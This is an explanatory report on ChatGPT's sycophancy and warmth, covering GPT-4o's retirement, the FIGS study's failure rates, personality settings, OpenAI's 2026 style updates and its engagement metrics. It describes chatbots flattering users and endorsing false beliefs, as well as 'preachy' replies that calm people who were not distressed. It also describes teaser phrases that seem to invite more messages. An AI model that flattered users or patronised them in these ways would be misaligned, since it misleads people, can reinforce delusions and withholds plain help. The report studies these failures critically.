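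OpenAI had already trained the August version against flattery, but it still did badly on two of the three subjects. Most of the improvement came later, when the company trained the model specifically to respond to people in distress. The test exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI built the questions on mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, as it explains in an addendum to GPT-5's system card.

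The sample answers OpenAI published also show some warmth. In one, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model thanks them for explaining how they feel, then states, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It also suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. The example shows that a reply can comfort someone while completely contradicting them, but because it was hand-picked, it can't show how often ChatGPT answers this well.

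### The case for GPT-4o's warmth

Some users thought GPT-4o's warmth was good for them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, quotes one who wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Others, like the Reddit user who objected to the "bait-and-switch", have credited ChatGPT with helping their mental health. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes people for whom it was an accessible form of therapy. Some argued that what critics call sycophancy is validation, an established technique in psychotherapy.

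The clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help people who are neurodivergent or socially excluded to practise social skills, or to keep track of their thoughts as in a journal. She also warned that people who relied on GPT-4o might grieve for it as they would for a friend. Because people with little other support may be worse off without a warm chatbot, even an imperfect one, OpenAI could not assume that removing the model was the cautious choice for everyone.

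Many users also resented the idea that OpenAI should protect them. They were adults, most had never had a crisis, and they objected to a company changing a style they liked because of risks to other people. OpenAI's staff had argued about the same issue in 2020, when some thought letting Replika use the company's technology was too risky and others said adults should be free to choose. OpenAI estimates that more than 99.8% of weekly users show no sign of heightened attachment. If warmth comforts many of them and seriously harms very few, making ChatGPT colder for everyone could do more harm than good.

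The evidence of benefit has the same weakness as the evidence of harm, since both consist mostly of individual stories. Anyone who dismisses the users who say GPT-4o helped them should be equally careful about concluding from other people's stories that it caused their illness. But overlooking a real harm can be fatal, while overlooking a real benefit usually means someone loses comfort or convenience. That difference justifies special care with people in danger, but not, by itself, a cold manner with everyone else.

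The argument from choice is strongest for style, because adults can tell whether a chatbot sounds friendly and decide whether they like it. They are much less able to tell whether it is flattering them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described agreeing answers as objective about as often as critical ones. Someone who chooses a warm chatbot has therefore not knowingly chosen to be misled. The argument also doesn't cover children such as Adam Raine, who was 16.

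### Where warmth and flattery come apart

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, a 2026 study, suggests that people don't usually equate flattery with warmth, so a company may be able to offer warmth without flattery. Participants rated answers that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They found the critical answers the least warm, but in most situations they rated supportive answers that stopped short of flattery as warmer than sycophantic ones.

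Cheng and colleagues also found that a reply's style and its agreement with the reader had different effects. In their experiment with disputes from Reddit, they varied whether the reply sounded human or machine-like and whether it took the reader's side. Taking the reader's side raised people's belief that they were right by 2.1 points on the rating scale. A human-like style changed it by 0.3, which could easily be chance. On moral questions, the human-like style made people trust the critical reply somewhat more, but it didn't increase their trust in the agreeing one. A human-like style isn't quite the same as warmth, but this result suggests that a friendlier manner could help people accept advice they don't want to hear.

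*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight current models can be warm without being sycophantic, using conversations with a simulated user who keeps pressing for agreement. In a typical case, a team leader is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and insists it was deliberate. A good answer recognises the anger without accepting the accusation. The researchers counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model gave in, praised too much or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of conversations, they counted a conversation as cold if the model ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices.

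They ran the models with ordinary instructions, with instructions to put accuracy first, and, for four of the models, with instructions that also asked for proportionate warmth. These are the failure rates for two of the four, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

| Instructions | Gemini: sycophantic | Gemini: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
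| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

Telling models only to be accurate made them much less sycophantic but also much colder, which is roughly what users said had happened with GPT-5. Asking for both accuracy and warmth removed most of the sycophancy without making the models any colder. The models still flattered less when they weren't asked to be warm, so some conflict between the two goals remained.

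The rates are high because the researchers designed the conversations to provoke failures. They also adjusted the combined instructions by hand to do well on their own test, so the same wording might work less well elsewhere. But the severe trade-off under the accuracy instructions was avoidable, at least in these conversations.

A developer would have to check for more than one kind of flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats excessive praise and agreement with false claims as distinct behaviours. A model could therefore stop praising every question and still endorse the user's mistakes.

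A friendly tone and an accurate acknowledgement of what someone feels are the easiest parts of warmth to separate from flattery, since neither requires a model to agree with anything. Reassurance is harder to separate, because it's only honest when things are likely to be all right. Taking someone's side is the hardest. In conflicts between people who were close, participants in the five-level study rated the most extreme flattery as warmer than milder flattery. Pulipaka and colleagues' models also failed most often in conversations about family and friends. A person who has just quarrelled with their sister may feel supported only by agreement, which a chatbot that has heard one side can't honestly give.

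## Have personality settings and later updates ended the complaints?

People disagree about how warm a chatbot should be, so OpenAI decided to let them choose. When it launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, it added more ready-made personalities to ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, said "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5*. Altman had said much the same in August, when the company was making GPT-5 warmer.

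The default personality still caused trouble. Between 22 January and 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced five changes to the style of ChatGPT's fast "Instant" models. In November, a plan to merge two of ChatGPT's modes started another protest about its personality.

### What users can set

Before GPT-5.1, ChatGPT offered four alternatives to its default style, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd in Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). With GPT-5.1, OpenAI renamed Listener "Friendly" and Robot "Efficient", and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. On 19 December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. Users can set each to more, less or default. Together with the seven styles now on offer, these controls allow 567 combinations, not counting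 custom instructions.

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a help page, shows how the warmth setting changes an answer to a request for job interview tips. The warmer answer begins "You've got this," while the less warm one uses a neutral tone to recommend researching the company and practising responses. The less warm setting is supposed to keep answers just as long and complete, so OpenAI is trying to change the tone without changing the content. But "You've got this" is also a prediction, made without any information about the person's chances. It does no harm before a job interview, but similar reassurance could mislead someone about to put their savings into a business.

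The Nerdy style combined a system prompt with its own reward signal, and the other styles may well work the same way. The help page doesn't explain how the warmth and emoji controls work, but it words them like short instructions to a model, so ChatGPT probably adds them to its system prompt. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a journalist who spent a weekend with the controls found that they took effect at once and made ChatGPT sound like anything from a human resources representative to an overly dramatic friend.

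### What the settings cannot change

According to OpenAI's help page on the styles, a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. It also isn't meant to affect emails, résumés, code or other things ChatGPT writes for the user. Someone who has chosen Friendly and asks for a program to calculate shipping costs should get ordinary code. Memories and custom instructions can override a style, so Quirky may hardly show if ChatGPT has stored a preference for serious answers.

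Simo's team promised the same capabilities under every style, but that does not guarantee equal accuracy, because a model can be capable of a correct answer and still not give it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, even instructing a model to be warm tended to lower its accuracy. OpenAI's two help pages give no accuracy or sycophancy scores for the styles.

OpenAI's sample answers differ in substance as well as tone. Asked whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the Default style answers "Technically… maybe", Efficient answers "Possible but limited", and Candid answers "not really". Chance could explain a difference this small, and the question is trivial. But if the styles differed in the same way about a business plan, a user's choice of tone would also affect whether ChatGPT judged the plan workable.

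OpenAI recommends Candid for decisions where "sugarcoating would get in the way". Candid presumably means blunter wording, since the Model Spec requires every style to avoid sycophancy. But the people who most need a frank answer may never look for this setting if they mistake agreement for objectivity, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did.

Users can also lose a style they like, as happened when OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in mid-March 2026. The style's verbal habits remained. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5, which launched without Nerdy, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

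### "Take a breath"

The goblin investigation had begun with complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI changed the tone of its successor, GPT-5.2 Instant, twice within three weeks. On 22 January 2026 it made the model "more conversational" so that exchanges would feel smoother. On 10 February it made the model "more measured and grounded in tone", saying that this suited the context of conversations better. The two aims are compatible, but the second change suggests that OpenAI thought the model had become too effusive for some conversations.

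By then, many users found ChatGPT preachy. It told them to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling", or assured them that they weren't broken, when they only wanted information. Some said on Reddit that they felt "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. One user said that nobody had ever calmed down because someone told them to. Entrepreneur doesn't say which model these people were using, but it was most likely GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI was about to replace.

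OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March. It posted on X that it had heard the feedback "loud and clear" and that the new model "reduces the cringe". In the release note, OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary caveats, dead ends and "overly declarative" phrases. It also acknowledged that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. OpenAI did not say where the therapeutic language had come from.

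One possible source is the safety training from the previous autumn. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to detect signs of distress more accurately and to respond in language that felt "supportive and grounding". Later that month, it added examples to the Model Spec in which the model acknowledges a person's feelings without endorsing a false belief. If later models learned to respond this way, they would sometimes do so with people who were not distressed.

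Such mistakes could easily outnumber the correct uses. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If those are the users in danger, and the model wrongly treated 1% of everyone else as distressed, it would try to calm nearly seven people who didn't need it for every person who did. With a billion weekly users, it would wrongly treat about ten million people as distressed each week.

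OpenAI hasn't confirmed this explanation, but could check it by asking the October model and its successors the same ordinary questions and counting the calming phrases in their answers. It would also need to test GPT-5.3 on messages from people in real distress, because a model that tells fewer people to breathe may have become better at recognising who needs help, or may just offer help less often. The release note has no figures for either.

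### Teasers, bullet points and swearing

OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant again on 16 March, 13 days after releasing it. The update reduced what the company called "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" or offers to tell the user three more things. OpenAI said it wanted to improve the tone of ChatGPT's follow-ups.

Phrases like these invite another message, so they could have become common the same way the flattery of April 2025 did, if OpenAI again favoured versions that people used more. OpenAI has published nothing showing that this happened with GPT-5.3. The habit may also be older than GPT-5.3, because Surge AI's evaluators had already noticed that GPT-5 ended its answers with formulaic offers to draft or outline something.

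On 28 May OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". It said answers would be easier to read, more natural in everyday conversation and better paced when people wanted practical help. In 2023 users had complained that answers were too short, and some had said the same of GPT-5. Users had already been able to ask for fewer headers and lists for five months, so OpenAI evidently didn't think the setting was enough. None of the four controls sets the length of an answer. The Efficient style comes closest, but it also makes ChatGPT plainer.

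In August 2026, ChatGPT began swearing in conversations with some users. Graham Barlow, an editor at TechRadar, was chatting with it about characters in the series *Jujutsu Kaisen* when it used the f-word. He had written "God damn" earlier but had not used the f-word himself. Colleagues had noticed the same thing, and he found two Reddit threads about it. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, he writes that he liked the change but doubted that everyone would.

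Barlow suspected the cause was the Model Spec, which OpenAI had revised that week. Under the Spec, models avoid swearing by default, but context can override this without an explicit request. OpenAI's example is a user who asks for a realistic pirate. Barlow thought his own strong opinions about the characters might have had the same effect.

The rule could explain why OpenAI would tolerate some swearing, but it doesn't explain a change within days very well. OpenAI's summary of the August revision covers teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, and doesn't mention swearing. A new sentence in the Spec also doesn't affect a model until OpenAI trains or instructs the model to follow it. A more likely cause is the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI tuned for everyday conversation that month, since a model that matches people's tone more closely may also swear when they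 do. Barlow didn't know whether OpenAI had intended the change, and the company had not confirmed a cause.

### OpenAI retires its style guidance

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The company also removed most of its detailed guidance on style. It argued that the right style depends on a person's language, culture and tastes, and that their feedback and context show what they prefer, as Infobae reported.

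Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of the user. A model that follows the new Spec should work out someone's preferences from what they say and do. This goes further than the settings, which require users to know what they want and where to ask for it.

The danger is that a model will learn to tell each person what they like to hear. OpenAI tried to prevent this by keeping a firmer rule about objectivity. Users may ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model should not assume they want one. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives supporters' and critics' arguments, while the bad one takes the Democratic side without saying so.

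The political example is clear because politics has recognisable sides. It is harder to tell where adapting style becomes misrepresentation when someone who has responded well to encouragement for months shows ChatGPT a weak novel. The model is supposed to adapt its style, including how encouraging it is, but too much encouragement would misrepresent the novel.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the cuts for a different reason. The old Spec had sections telling models to love humanity and be curious. He thought it was a mistake to treat these as style guidance and remove them, because loving humanity "is not a 'style' to then retire". Otherwise he found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also worried about what models would infer from OpenAI having to warn them against biased answers.

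The revision makes it harder for users to tell whether a change in ChatGPT's style is a fault. When the Spec described a default style in detail, users could compare ChatGPT's answers with it. If the right style is whatever suits each person, someone who finds ChatGPT too chatty can't easily show that it has departed from OpenAI's intentions.

The revision can't explain the complaints that followed within weeks. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was still exploring ways to train them on it.

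### Merging Chat and Work

In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, a mode for tasks such as making presentations. Users ran through their usage limits quickly and struggled to find their chats in the redesigned desktop app, and many didn't know which mode to use. Thibault Sottiaux, a product lead at OpenAI, conceded that "we didn't get everything quite right", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*.

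OpenAI next planned to combine Chat and Work so that people could ask questions and get tasks done without switching tabs. Mangalam (2026) described the plan on 2 November in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*. Later that month, OpenAI gave the combined version to a small group of Pro subscribers, and Sottiaux asked for feedback. The company intends to extend it to more users in December.

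Some feedback was harsh. One Reddit user wrote that "every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone" and said casual chat had become a headache of "would you like me to…" and lists of options. On X, Melissa Kampers called GPT-6.2 Sol "a terrible Chat model" and argued that people who use Chat want a conversational partner, not a more efficient worker. Another user asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 until it had a decent replacement.

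Barlow collected these reactions in TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* and asked each of the two existing modes how it was, to compare them. Work replied, "I'm doing well, Graham. Good to hear from you." Chat added a smiling emoji, a remark about Mondays and AI, and a question about his morning. A single exchange proves little, but the two modes were supposed to differ. When OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for conversation in August, it kept the tuned version out of Work. If the merged product relies on a model suited to Work, users lose that tuning.

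The Reddit user's complaint also exposes a weakness in the settings. Because instructions and style controls adjust an underlying model, the same choices can produce a different character when OpenAI changes that model or its system prompt. It isn't clear whether the merged version failed to apply this user's choices or applied them to a less expressive model. Testers could get something closer to the old Chat by selecting "Latest" in the model menu, which suggests the model was at least part of the problem. Barlow couldn't tell whether OpenAI would keep that option.

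Many objections were about money and limits. Chat and Work will share one allowance, so someone who uses it for presentations may have less left for difficult questions. One subscriber was looking for alternatives because they had paid to ask a leading model anything at any time and didn't trust the quality of Instant's answers.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that most subscribers should not reach their limits more often, though the heaviest users might. Conversations with Instant won't count towards the allowance and can continue after it runs out. Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work*, which relays these comments from TechCrunch, does not report any response to the complaints about personality.

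Barlow struggled to find anyone who had received the merged version and liked it. That is a warning for OpenAI, but it is a poor measure of what users think, because the trial was small and satisfied users seldom post about an interface. Pro subscribers may also care more than free users about ChatGPT's manner or its limits.

### How sycophantic is ChatGPT now?

The complaints about OpenAI's 2026 updates don't show whether ChatGPT still flatters people, because a model can stop telling users to breathe and still approve of their bad ideas.

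The best recent evidence is the FIGS study by Pulipaka and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of conversations under ordinary instructions. Comparing this figure with the score of about 5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 doesn't show that sycophancy had returned, because OpenAI used a different set of messages and FIGS counted a failure in a whole conversation under sustained pressure. GPT-6 Astra also isn't the default model for most people. A fair test of ChatGPT would use the default models in the product itself, with the usual system prompt, and with memory and the warmth control turned both on and off.

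TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, published in September 2026, reports that recent versions of ChatGPT felt less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but that Reddit users were divided about whether AI had become less sycophantic. Users can probably judge how often ChatGPT compliments them better than how often it wrongly agrees with them, because mistaken agreement is harder to notice.

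OpenAI has the data to settle much of this. For GPT-5, it published sycophancy scores and a comparison with GPT-4o based on live use. Its release notes for the five style changes between January and May 2026 contain no such scores, so users can't tell whether ChatGPT became more sycophantic as it became more conversational.

### Overcorrection or too many users?

One reading of these events is that OpenAI overcorrects when it fixes a fault, and the fix becomes the next complaint. Another is that a product with a billion users will draw complaints whatever OpenAI does. If only one user in 10,000 objected to a style, that would still be 100,000 people, more than enough to sustain a week of complaints on Reddit.

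| Change by OpenAI | Complaint that followed | Does overcorrection fit? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 trained against flattery | Too cold | Yes |
| Warmer GPT-5, then GPT-5.1 | Overfamiliar | Yes |
| Training to recognise distress | Preachy and patronising | Plausibly |
| GPT-5.3 made less preachy | Teaser phrases | No |
| Chat and Work combined | Too businesslike | No, because it was a change of product |

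Overcorrection best explains the complaints up to early 2026, when the arguments were mostly about warmth. It explains the later complaints poorly, because removing patronising advice doesn't obviously produce teasers, and long bulleted answers are not the opposite of patronising advice or teasers.

The order of the complaints is weaker evidence that OpenAI keeps overshooting than it seems, because users who want different things would produce much the same order. If half of users like a warm chatbot and half like a plain one, the first half will complain when OpenAI makes the default plainer, and the second half will complain when it makes the default warmer again. OpenAI would appear to be overshooting each time, even though no default would have pleased both groups. As far as anyone can tell, the people who objected to GPT-5's "Good question" in August 2025 were not the people who had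 been upset about losing GPT-4o a week earlier.

If OpenAI has been overcorrecting, a moderate level of warmth should leave far fewer people dissatisfied than either extreme. If people's tastes are simply too varied, about the same share should be dissatisfied at every level, though different people would make up that share.

OpenAI could find out whether a better default exists by giving randomly chosen users different levels of warmth for a few weeks, then asking a random sample of each group whether ChatGPT was too warm, too cold or about right. If, say, 30% were unhappy at either extreme and 8% in the middle, a better default exists. If about 30% were unhappy at every level, the company should spend less effort on the default and more on helping people find the settings. Counting posts can't replace this experiment, because the people who post are not a random sample of users.

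If the settings work, the experiment should also show complaints about tone falling among users who chose their own level of warmth. Nerdy's small share of ChatGPT's responses doesn't show how many people use the other styles or whether they are happier for it. If hardly anyone changes the default, even excellent controls will do little for those who dislike it.

Neither reading explains faults that almost nobody would choose, and a warmth control won't remove them. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a badly designed reward, and its teaser phrases may have had a similar origin. OpenAI found the goblin habit by counting words across versions of the model, after users had complained and a safety researcher had asked it to include those words. It could count teasers, calming phrases and swear words the same way before each release, instead of waiting for Reddit users to notice them.

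## Whose approval counts when users disagree?

OpenAI's own tests can be as misleading as Reddit. In April 2025, users in its A/B test preferred HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, and came back to it more often. Within days of its release, other users were mocking it. Both groups may have reported their reactions accurately.

An average can rise while a minority is much worse off. Suppose that 60% of users return the next day, and that a new version raises this to 62% for 19 users out of 20 but lowers it to 40% for the twentieth. The overall rate rises to 60.9%, so the new version does better in the test. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had that April, one in 20 would be 25 million people. OpenAI could find them only by examining groups of users separately, and it would have to guess which groups to examine. OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show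 in enough detail how sycophantic HH was.

Praise may also please people once and annoy them after a week, as Kelsey Piper's comparison with New Coke suggested. Complaints about HH began within a day or so of its release, too soon for users to have tired of HH itself. But they had already spent a month with the March version, which also flattered them, so many may have been losing patience with flattery by the time HH came out.

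The release also made the flattery public. People in the A/B test saw only their own conversations, so they could believe that ChatGPT was especially impressed with them. Once screenshots circulated, users could see it praising other people's ideas too, including one for a soggy cereal cafe. That probably made the compliments mean less even to people who had enjoyed them, an effect that no private test would have revealed.

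Finally, people who post about a chatbot differ from people who don't. Several of the critics quoted in the press were writers or worked in technology, and had more reason than most to distrust compliments from a machine. They were a poor sample of ChatGPT's users, but they could still be right. An answer that congratulates someone for stopping their medication is bad no matter how many testers like it. Emoji and the length of a greeting are matters of taste, so it matters a great deal how many people prefer each style.

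### What OpenAI counts

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tracking was controversial at the time because colleagues, who were used to judging a project by how impressive it was, asked why it would matter "if people use the thing or not". By April 2025, the rates at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

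OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Spokesperson Hannah Wong told the reporters that the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5 launched, gives the same reason. The company wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks and that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked".

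A return rate has an advantage over a count of minutes because it doesn't reward ChatGPT for dragging out a conversation. But someone who comes back every day because ChatGPT solves their problems counts the same as someone who comes back because it keeps agreeing that they live in a simulation. Some of the people in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation returned daily for many hours. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Return rates can also miss real help, since someone who gets a complete answer about a tax form may have no reason to come back until next year.

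In an interview transcribed in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), the host asked Turley to divide 100 points among measures such as daily users, subscribers and retention. He put them all on long-term retention because he judged lasting value by "whether enough people are coming back in three months". Most novelty has worn off by then, but flattery would still raise retention if people kept enjoying it. Turley also said there was no single thing OpenAI could optimise for.

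OpenAI has also presented heavier use as a benefit. In its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Message counts alone are weak evidence that users were better off. People may well have been finding more uses for ChatGPT, but they would also send more messages if answers were incomplete or if each one ended with a teaser.

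### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 launched, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that listed goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

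A team that needs 5% more daily users by December has a reason to favour whichever candidate model brings people back, as HH had. But that goal is not evidence that OpenAI wanted a more flattering chatbot. Turley told BG2Pod that better models had produced only about a third of ChatGPT's past growth, and that the rest came from features such as search and from removing obstacles such as the login requirement.

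On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red". In his memo, he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google had released a widely praised model two weeks earlier. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted staff to focus on one goal.

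In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) of The Wall Street Journal described Altman as putting mass popularity through ChatGPT ahead of more ambitious projects. According to Tangermann's summary of their report, *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and thought OpenAI should top LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Tangermann concluded that the company was trying to increase engagement even at the risk of making its models more sycophantic.

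The phrase "user signals" is too broad to support that conclusion, since it covers both a thumbs-down on a broken program and a complaint about preachy advice. The wish to top LM Arena is more worrying, because its rankings come from votes between single answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users were wrong about morals or relationships, the site's voters clearly favoured the more agreeable answer. A company that trained its models to win those votes could bring back the excessive agreeableness it had spent 2025 trying to remove.

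OpenAI had its own reasons to want more users. The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT missed the company's target of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### How many people still chose GPT-4o?

OpenAI also cited usage figures when it announced on 29 January 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It wrote that GPT-5.2 accounted for most usage and that just 0.1% of users picked GPT-4o on a given day (OpenAI, 2026). It did not say how many people that was, and press estimates varied widely. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated about 100,000 by assuming 100 million daily users, while the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, in a news item, estimated about 800,000 by taking 0.1% of weekly users.

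The smaller estimate is slightly too low. The last official number reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* was 800 million weekly users. Each of them used ChatGPT on at least one day of the week, so the average day had at least 800 million ÷ 7, or about 114 million, users. The true number was probably much higher, because many people use ChatGPT on more than one day a week.

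| What the 0.1% is a share of | People choosing GPT-4o each day | As a share of 50 million subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users, if everyone came one day a week (114 million) | 114,000 | 0.2% |
| Daily users, if people came three days a week on average (343 million) | 343,000 | 0.7% |
| All weekly users (800 million) | 800,000 | 1.6% |

Because 0.1% could be rounded from anything between 0.05% and 0.15%, the range widens to between 57,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI wrote about choices made "each day", which most naturally means a share of daily users, so the number is most likely a few hundred thousand.

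The table includes the last column because free users could not choose GPT-4o. Only paying subscribers could choose among models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*. So more than nine in ten of the users counted in calculating the 0.1% could not choose GPT-4o. A daily figure also leaves out subscribers who chose GPT-4o on other days. If its users typically chose it two days a week, 3.5 times as many people used it in a week as on any one day.

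The figure supports OpenAI's point that few people were using GPT-4o. It can't show that only one user in a thousand preferred the model, or how much the model mattered to those who did. A group's small size also doesn't settle what a company owes its members. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and it retrained GPT-5 partly for their sake.

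The people who liked GPT-4o also had influence far out of proportion to their number. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Hundreds of millions of people who had never posted a complaint then used those models.

### Comparisons without labels

Blind comparisons avoid some of these problems because people judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. In Surge AI's test, which covered only personal and casual conversations, 48% preferred GPT-4o and 43% preferred GPT-5.

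An anonymous developer also built a website where anyone could do a blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5's fast model. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, visitors judged 5, 10 or 20 pairs of answers, then found out which model they had picked more often. A slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. Many technical users liked its directness, while people who wanted emotional support or help with creative work often still chose GPT-4o.

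These results are weak evidence about users in general. VentureBeat gives no tally, and people chose whether to take the test and whether to post their results. Someone who had loudly demanded GPT-4o and then picked GPT-5 might well have kept quiet. Individual results were also unreliable, because a person with no preference would split 20 votes 12 to 8, or more unevenly, about half the time.

The developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, since their usual styles would have revealed which was which. That made the comparison fairer in that respect, but it also removed some of what people missed about GPT-4o, so the test could not detect a preference for its long replies.

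Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranks models by votes that users cast during ordinary conversations. After an adjustment for style, GPT-5's chat version tied for first place with two of Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-4o was not in the ranking, so the votes don't show whether people preferred it to GPT-5. They suggest that a model with a reputation for coldness could please voters as well as its rivals, though Scale AI may have tested the warmer August 2025 version.

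GPT-5's reasoning model did much worse. It ranked 14th at the low thinking setting, 19th at medium and 21st at high, although other benchmarks suggest that more thinking improves its performance. Scale AI then asked people to write prompts specifically for comparing GPT-5 with other models, and the reasoning version still lost most of its contests against 11 of 12 opponents. A developer who trained only for votes like these might get a more popular model that is somewhat worse at hard problems.

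Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5 won a large majority in the blind tests. Going by Surge AI's figures, whichever model OpenAI made the default, more than four in ten users would have been given the one they liked less.

### Choice in the moment and choice on reflection

When users disagree, OpenAI could follow what most of them choose and return to. People usually know best what they came to ChatGPT for. Returning takes time and subscribing costs money, so these choices are better evidence of what people value than their answers to a survey. OpenAI argued along these lines in August 2025, when it wrote that people will subscribe "for the long haul" if ChatGPT helps them. Otherwise, a few employees would decide what is good for a billion people, and their tastes may be no better than anyone else's.

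The opposing argument is that people often choose things in the moment that they would reject on reflection. VentureBeat quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who said that "humans want self-destructive things" and that companies like OpenAI have a strong incentive to supply them. It also quotes the anthropologist Webb Keane, who calls sycophancy a "dark pattern", meaning a design that manipulates users for profit, and compares it to infinite scrolling. Sun's argument requires only that the incentive exists, whereas Keane's implies that someone intended the manipulation, which nobody has established about HH.

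Cheng and colleagues' experiments support Sun's view, since people might well withdraw a high rating if they learned that the answer had made them less willing to apologise.

But users who reflect on a warm chatbot don't always side with its critics. Many of GPT-4o's defenders had talked with it for months, had heard the case against it and were paying to keep it, so their preference was well considered. Someone with a delusion, however, may go on endorsing the chatbot that reinforces it for as long as the delusion lasts. Asking people what they think on reflection would therefore identify flattery that they tire of or regret, but could miss the most dangerous cases. For those, OpenAI needs evidence that doesn't depend on the user's approval, such as the clinicians' reviews it commissioned in 2025.

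ChatGPT's responses also affect people other than the user. If ChatGPT persuades a user that they were right in a quarrel, the user may not apologize, and the other person has no way to rate the response.

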